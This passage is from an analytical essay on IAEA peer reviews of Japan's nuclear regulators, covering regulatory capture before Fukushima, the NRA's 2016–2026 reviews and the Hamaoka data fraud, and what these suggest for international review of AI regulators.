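However, the IAEA did not completely reject the 2007 conclusion. In its summary of the chapter on regulation, it cites the mission and other peer reviews as evidence that Japan had the organisations and systems needed to meet IAEA standards, and attributes the weaknesses to how they worked. A few paragraphs later, it repeats that NISA lacked the required legal independence. These statements can hardly both be true, since the standards required the regulator to be independent of bodies promoting nuclear power.

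The IAEA's 2015 study is only partly independent support for NAIIC's finding, because much of its evidence on relations between regulators and companies, including the description of them as "cozy", comes from NAIIC. The agreement between the two reports shows that the IAEA's experts found NAIIC's evidence credible, not that they uncovered the same facts themselves.

### Was it capture?

Brookings' *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown* distinguishes three kinds of regulatory failure: a lack of resources, poor management and technical expertise, and capture. Japan probably had all three, but they call for different remedies. More money and training may help a weak regulator, but they won't make a captured one willing to confront the industry.

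The IAEA's preferred explanation is a shared belief that the plants were safe. Its experts sorted about 4,900 facts by topic and period, and concluded that regulators, companies and the public had all assumed that sound engineering would protect the plants and had reinforced one another's confidence. In the foreword to the IAEA's summary report, Director General Yukiya Amano called this assumption a major factor in the accident.

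An episode in Niigata Prefecture, where the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant is located, illustrates this belief. After the 2007 earthquake, the prefecture considered an evacuation drill that combined an earthquake with a nuclear emergency. NISA replied that this combination was extremely unlikely, and other agencies worried that the drill would give residents the wrong idea. The prefecture instead held a drill based on a heavy snowfall scenario.

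The ten-year review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident describes a related habit it calls "homework style" regulation. The regulator sets detailed tasks, the companies complete them, and everyone concludes that the plants are safe. This habit fits the 2007 reviewers' impression of a domineering NISA.

Belief is only part of the explanation. TEPCO admitted after the accident that it had feared having to shut down its reactors if it announced that a tsunami might exceed its assumptions. A company can sincerely think a disaster is very unlikely and still have a financial reason not to investigate the risk closely. The request for a "composition" is also hard to explain by belief alone, because a regulator confident in its reasons would not need the companies to write them.

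A better defence of NISA is that it shared its work with the NSC and JNES and had weak legal powers. It could not issue binding regulations and had no legal basis for ordering older plants to meet new technical standards. NAIIC criticised NISA for leaving reinforcements to TEPCO's discretion, but NISA may not have been able to order all of them. It could still have made TEPCO's delays public, set interim deadlines or asked the government for stronger powers.

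NISA did shut all of TEPCO's nuclear plants for inspection after the 2002 falsification scandal, which suggests that oversight had not ceased. NAIIC's finding is more convincing if it is narrowed to say that regulators could punish misconduct but repeatedly gave way when a new requirement threatened the operation of existing reactors. Weak expertise and the belief that the reactors were safe made this easier, and the industry exploited both in its lobbying.

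### Cause and hindsight

An independent regulator might not have prevented the accident, even if the existing regulators were captured. NAIIC believed that the accident could have been prevented, but Japan's Supreme Court ruled on 17 June 2022, in four lawsuits brought by about 3,700 people, that the state was not liable.

The judges held, by three votes to one, that the state did not have to pay damages. The majority reasoned that if the METI minister had ordered TEPCO to protect the plant, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall designed for the tsunami it had estimated in 2008. The real tsunami was much larger and came over a different part of the site, so the majority concluded that it would probably have flooded the plant anyway. They did not decide whether the government should have foreseen a tsunami. Justice Mamoru Miura dissented, arguing that the minister should have acted and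 that watertight buildings could have prevented the accident.

The ruling concerns legal causation, so it does not clear NISA of capture. The majority's argument also depends on a seawall being the only likely response, but French engineers had already used watertight doors as well as walls, and preparing for a long blackout would not have required predicting the height of the wave. Still, the judges had a point that a regulator's failure, even a bad one, may not have caused the accident that followed.

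Hindsight also affects the evidence for regulatory capture. Investigators looked for decisions connected with the accident rather than a fair sample of everything NISA did. The IAEA warned that such decisions look clearer once the outcome is known. Asking what already existed when the IAEA team visited Tokyo in June 2007 partly corrects for this.

| Evidence | Date | Could the 2007 team have found it? |
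|---|---|---|
| NISA's subordination to the METI minister | From 2001 | Yes; the team knew about it |
| Voluntary severe accident measures | From 1992 | Yes; the team recorded them |
| The companies' part in the blackout report | 1992–93 | Only if someone had disclosed it |
| Shared information on what a large tsunami would do | From 2006 | Perhaps, by asking NISA or TEPCO directly |
| Estimates of waves of about 9 and more than 15 metres | 2008 | No |
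| TEPCO's failure to finish the seismic checks on time | From 2009 | No |
| Lobbying against binding severe accident rules | Mainly from 2010 | No |

Some of the most damaging evidence did not yet exist in June 2007, so even a more thorough mission could not have found it. The follow-up planned for February 2010 would have come after the 2008 tsunami estimates and eight months after TEPCO missed the deadline for its seismic checks. Reviewers could then have asked NISA, without any legal powers, whether the final reports had arrived.

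## Later IAEA reviews and proposals for reviewing AI regulators

### A new regulator and an old recommendation

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an external bureau of the Ministry of the Environment. The IAEA's *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) describes how the new law separated the regulator from METI. The prime minister appoints the NRA's chair and commissioners with parliament's consent, and the NRA writes its own binding rules. It can also make operators upgrade existing plants to meet new requirements, a power NISA lacked. Staff of the NRA's secretariat may not transfer to government bodies that promote nuclear energy, under a "no-return rule" that took full effect after five years.

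Nineteen senior regulators from 17 countries reviewed the new arrangements in January 2016. Their leader was Philippe Jamet, who had taken the IAEA's seismic specialists to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in August 2007. Unlike the 2007 reviewers, they distinguished legal independence from independence in practice. They found that the law clearly separated the NRA from METI and wrote that the NRA's openness and some of its actions suggested "effective (de facto) independence". They also met METI officials and visited Takahama, a municipality next to a nuclear plant, whereas the 2007 team had met no local governments.

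The 2016 team did cite a decision in which the NRA confronted another public body. After repeated safety violations at the Monju fast reactor, the NRA had recommended that the science ministry find a new operator to replace the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. This is better evidence of independence than anything the 2007 team offered, but because the operator was a state research organisation, the case shows independence from another ministry more clearly than from the power companies.

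The team also repeated the request in Recommendation 7 of the 2007 report that inspectors have free access to plants. Fox News' *Japan to raise nuke safety check competency per IAEA review* reported that, nine years after that report, the IAEA still found inspections reactive, inflexible and lacking free access. Japan's 150 inspectors took a two-week course, compared with two years of training for American inspectors. The NRA promised to revise the law, nearly double its inspection staff and send some of them to the United States to train.

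Fukui Prefecture, which has several nuclear plants, later explained the delay by saying that officials had considered changing the inspection system before the accident but had not done enough, even though the 2007 mission had pointed out the problem. After the accident, it said, the government gave priority to stricter safety standards and left inspections for later. Parliament amended the law in 2017. On 1 April 2020 a single inspection system replaced several separate ones, including periodic checks of equipment and checks on whether operators were following their safety rules.

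A follow-up team came in January 2020, ten weeks before the new system took effect. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to Japan* (2020), the team closed 10 of the 13 recommendations from 2016 and 12 of the 13 suggestions. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the reviewers listed inspectors' right to make unannounced inspections at any time among the NRA's achievements. It was too early to judge how inspectors would use this right.

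Japan received nearly the same advice in 2007 and 2016 but acted on it only the second time, so the quality of the advice does not explain the difference. By 2016, three reactors had melted down and Japan had a new regulator, the NRA, that wanted the change. The NRA had identified several of the 2016 team's issues in its self-assessment and put many of the remedies in its action plan. Foreign support probably helped it win the legal amendment and the extra inspectors. But without the accident, Japan might have taken much longer to act on Recommendation 7.

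The follow-up team's advice resembled that of 2007 in one respect. In a policy discussion with the NRA, the reviewers said that frequent communication with operators, both formal and informal, was "very positive and beneficial for nuclear safety". They also said that regulators could benefit from taking the operators' training courses. Both points are reasonable for an agency short of expertise, but informal contact and shared training can also lead a regulator to see things as the industry does.

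### What changed in the rules on peer review

The IAEA's member states adopted an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety in September 2011. It called on each country with nuclear plants to host regular IRRS missions, each with a follow-up within three years, and to assess the "effective independence" of its regulator. It also asked the IAEA to publish the results of peer reviews if the country agreed. All of this remained voluntary. Japan's 2020 follow-up came four years after the main mission, and its next full mission came ten years after the previous one.

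A binding European Union directive from 2009 already required member states to invite an international peer review of their nuclear regulators at least every ten years. A 2014 amendment strengthened the provisions on independence and added joint reviews of a chosen technical topic at least every six years. A member state therefore cannot postpone a review indefinitely, as Japan did with the follow-up planned for 2010. But it doesn't have to accept the reviewers' advice, and its regulator could change completely in the ten years between reviews.

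### The 2026 mission and the Hamaoka fraud

Eighteen experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff members reviewed Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) from 26 January to 6 February 2026. The NRA's annual account of its work, *原子力規制委員会の取組* (2026), describes how the agency prepared. Each division drafted answers to the IAEA's questions, and staff who knew the IAEA standards checked them. The commissioners approved the material in October 2025 and sent it to the IAEA on 25 November. During the mission, the NRA also arranged the additional interviews and documents that reviewers requested.

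According to the NRA's summary, the team found that the NRA had clear leadership and made decisions transparently. Japan's ambassador went further before the IAEA's Board of Governors on 2 March, saying that the IAEA had "observed a highly independent regulator" (Kaifu, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). The final report reached Japan on 6 May (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2026, *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*), so the government cited the favourable verdict two months before it had the full reasoning. Neither the NRA's summary nor Kaifu's statement mentions a decision in which the NRA had resisted pressure.

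The team's advice, as the NRA summarised it, was mostly about efficiency and staffing. The team recommended that the NRA match the strictness of regulation to the size of the risk (a "graded approach") more consistently, especially in licensing. The NRA had already listed this as a task in its self-assessment. The team also advised it to plan its staffing over several years so that it would keep the expertise it needed to make independent decisions. NAIIC had found that NISA lacked such expertise.

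Japanese campaigners saw a different threat to independence in the NRA's use of staff seconded from companies it regulated. On the second day of the mission, the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC) published *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), which objected to these secondments and to the NRA placing some of the staff in licensing departments and regional offices. In *劣化する原子力規制*, a presentation for Friends of the Earth Japan, Mitsuta (2026) used CNIC's figures to list 17 secondees from power companies and related firms. One of them, from a subsidiary of Chubu Electric Power, worked at the NRA's office for Chubu's Hamaoka plant.

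These numbers are small for an agency with 1,064 employees, as CNIC acknowledged, and the rules forbid secondees to handle matters involving their own company. Neither group showed that a secondee had influenced a decision. However, the no-return rule covers moves to ministries that promote nuclear power but not the return of people to the industry they came from.

Chubu was by then at the centre of a scandal. In 2015 it had applied to restart Units 3 and 4 at Hamaoka, where scientists expect a very large earthquake. To estimate the strongest shaking the plant might face, Chubu told the NRA it had run 20 simulations under different conditions and selected the one closest to the average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reported that its employees had actually picked the result they wanted first, then chosen 19 others that made it look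 average. According to Mitsuta, the NRA had accepted Chubu's estimate as broadly appropriate in September 2023.

The NRA learned of the deception in February 2025 from a whistleblower who used a reporting system under the reactor law. NRA officials questioned the informant and began meeting Chubu in May. On 18 December Chubu told them that its own investigation had confirmed misconduct, and on 5 January 2026 it made the case public. The NRA normally publishes its dealings with power companies but had not disclosed these meetings, partly to protect the informant, according to *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*.

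The NRA stopped reviewing the restart applications on 14 January and ordered Chubu to submit a full account. The Star's *Japan's nuclear watchdog starts probe of plant operator's HQ over data fraud* (2026) reported that NRA inspectors entered Chubu's headquarters in Nagoya on 26 January. The IAEA mission opened in Tokyo the same day, but neither the NRA's summary of the mission's findings nor Kaifu's statement mentions Hamaoka. The NRA covered the fraud in a separate chapter of its annual account, where it said it would later consider improving its review process.

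In July, after the reviewers had left, the NRA's secretariat found that Chubu had overwritten data after the investigation began, and the NRA's chairman said, "We suspect there was a cover-up," according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026). In September a committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reported that staff had felt pressured by senior management to manipulate the data. Chubu withdrew its restart applications, and its president and chairman announced their resignations. In November it submitted an improvement plan, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

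Mitsuta argues that the NRA has itself become captured, because it relies on operators' data, meets them constantly and has relaxed its rules. Her best example is the 40-year limit on reactor lifetimes, which parliament removed from the reactor law in 2023 after the NRA declined to defend it. She also notes that the NRA decided, for the time being, not to check other plants for similar fraud.

The Hamaoka case is weaker evidence of capture. Chubu deceived the NRA, and when the NRA found out, it halted the review and sent in inspectors. NISA, by contrast, had let TEPCO postpone its seismic checks for years. Both regulators depended on calculations supplied by the applicant. A visiting team could not have detected the fraud from the 20 results, because the deception was in how Chubu had chosen them. But even without inside information, the team could have asked how often the NRA examined the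 original records behind such a calculation.

### Public pressure in the United States

The IAEA reviewed the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in October 2010 and sent a follow-up team in February 2014. Until 2025, one could reasonably have seen the American agency as the opposite of NISA, because it was a separate commission whose members served fixed terms and it had a formal dissent procedure, which NISA lacked.

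In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered independent agencies, including the commission, to submit their significant regulations to the White House for review. In May he ordered the commission to rewrite its rules and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In June he dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. Supporters of these changes argue that slow and overcautious licensing has held back a useful source of energy, and that elected leaders should control the agencies they answer for.

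Peer reviewers add little when the pressure on a regulator is public, as it was in the American case, where the White House published the orders and the press reported the dismissal. They also have trouble finding private pressure, such as the NSC's 1992 request for a "composition" in Japan, which stayed private for almost 20 years. Peer reviews may still be useful in the American case because foreign regulators could examine whether the commission's technical decisions had changed. The reviews from 2010 and 2014 cannot show that.

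### Nuclear review as a model for AI

People who want international oversight of AI often mention the IAEA, usually for its inspections. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, with the authority to inspect systems and require audits. The IAEA has comparable authority in its safeguards work, where inspectors verify under binding agreements that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It has no such authority over the safety of power plants. None of the AI proposals discussed here uses the 2007 mission to Japan as a model or a warning.

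The closest proposal to an IRRS for AI is in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Robert Trager and colleagues (2023). It proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. This body would set minimum standards for AI oversight and check whether each government had adopted and enforced them. Participating countries would pass laws banning imports of goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and banning exports of specialised chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

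Trager and colleagues point to precedents in civil aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering. The money-laundering precedent is particularly relevant because the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the standards, relies on peer review. Officials from other countries rate a government's laws and, separately, how well those laws work in practice. The 2007 team did not separate the two in this way. The reviews can also have real consequences, because a country with bad enough results may go on a public "grey list", which makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with it.

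Certification would not solve the problem the IAEA team faced in Tokyo, since a certifying body using the same evidence would presumably have passed Japan too. Penalties might even make an honest verdict harder to reach. A government that could lose access to chips has more reason to hide its regulator's weaknesses, and reviewers will hesitate to fail a large economy. But Japan faced no penalty for not carrying out Recommendation 7, and a threat to its trade would surely have got the government's attention.

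Research on AI policy suggests what reviewers would need to look for. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Kevin Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about how the industry might capture policymakers. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems governments consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its control of information. The interviews show what experts worry about, not how much influence companies have. But most of these channels would not appear in a statute or an organisation chart. A regulator that depends on companies to tell it what their models can do is in much the same position as the NRA was with Chubu's simulations.

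The United Nations has so far concentrated on evidence and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess research on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which reviews national regulators. In November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called for agreement within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Such oversight could apply to AI companies, to the governments that regulate them, or to both. The Japanese case is mainly relevant to oversight of governments.

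### AI bodies inside ministries that promote AI

Several governments have placed their main AI safety body inside a department that also promotes the industry.

| Body | Where it sits | What the parent body promotes | Power to enforce rules on AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | AI investment and adoption | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce | American industry and technology exports | None |
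| Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under METI | Japan's technology industries | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission, in the department for digital policy | AI research, investment and computing facilities | Yes, for general-purpose AI models |

Japan's institute comes under METI, the ministry that housed NISA. It studies AI safety and publishes guidance but, unlike NISA, cannot license or punish anyone. The British and American bodies also lack these powers, and they test models largely by agreement with the companies. They have no enforcement decisions for a company to influence, but a company that dislikes their findings could stop cooperating, so they have a reason to be tactful.

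The IAEA's question about NISA applies more directly to the EU AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission also wants Europe to catch up in AI. That doesn't show that the office will be lenient, just as NISA's place inside METI didn't prove that industry had captured it. To find out, a reviewer would have to look at the office's first contested cases.

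### Voluntary review or binding audits

An AI version of the IRRS would start with serious disadvantages. No international standard sets out what an AI regulator must be and do, as GS-R-1 did for nuclear regulators. The EU's AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but that rule applies only within the EU and contains little detail for reviewers to use. Experienced reviewers would also be scarce. The IAEA could send Japan 18 experienced officials in 2026, while hardly any AI regulator has yet completed a major enforcement case. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, and neither government is likely to show the other's officials how it handles them.

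Speed is another difficulty. Japan took thirteen years to set up the inspection system that carried out Recommendation 7. The reactors to be inspected changed little in that time, but AI companies release new models every few months. A review that takes two years to arrange might assess rules written for systems that are no longer in use.

There is still a good case for voluntary reviews. They can begin without a treaty, and a government that has invited reviewers may speak more openly than one that expects a penalty. They can also strengthen a regulator in its own country, as the 2016 mission seems to have done for the NRA's inspectors. Reviews train the reviewers too. NISA's reviewers learned how Japan regulated nuclear plants, and the first reviewers of an AI regulator would learn at least as much. Because AI regulation has so few experienced officials, this training may be worth having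 even if the verdicts are unreliable.

The argument for binding audits is that voluntary reviewers cannot demand records. The 2007 team depended largely on what NISA chose to show it, whereas NAIIC, which investigated after the accident, could demand documents. An auditor with similar rights over AI regulators could choose a few disputed decisions and read the correspondence between officials and companies, without waiting until a disaster made clear which decisions mattered.

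Legal powers don't guarantee that an auditor will find anything, though. The NRA had far more authority over Chubu than any peer reviewer had over NISA, and Chubu still misled it for years. The fraud was discovered because someone who knew about it had a safe way to report it. An auditor of AI regulators would probably also need employees to report what they know, both in the companies and in the regulator.
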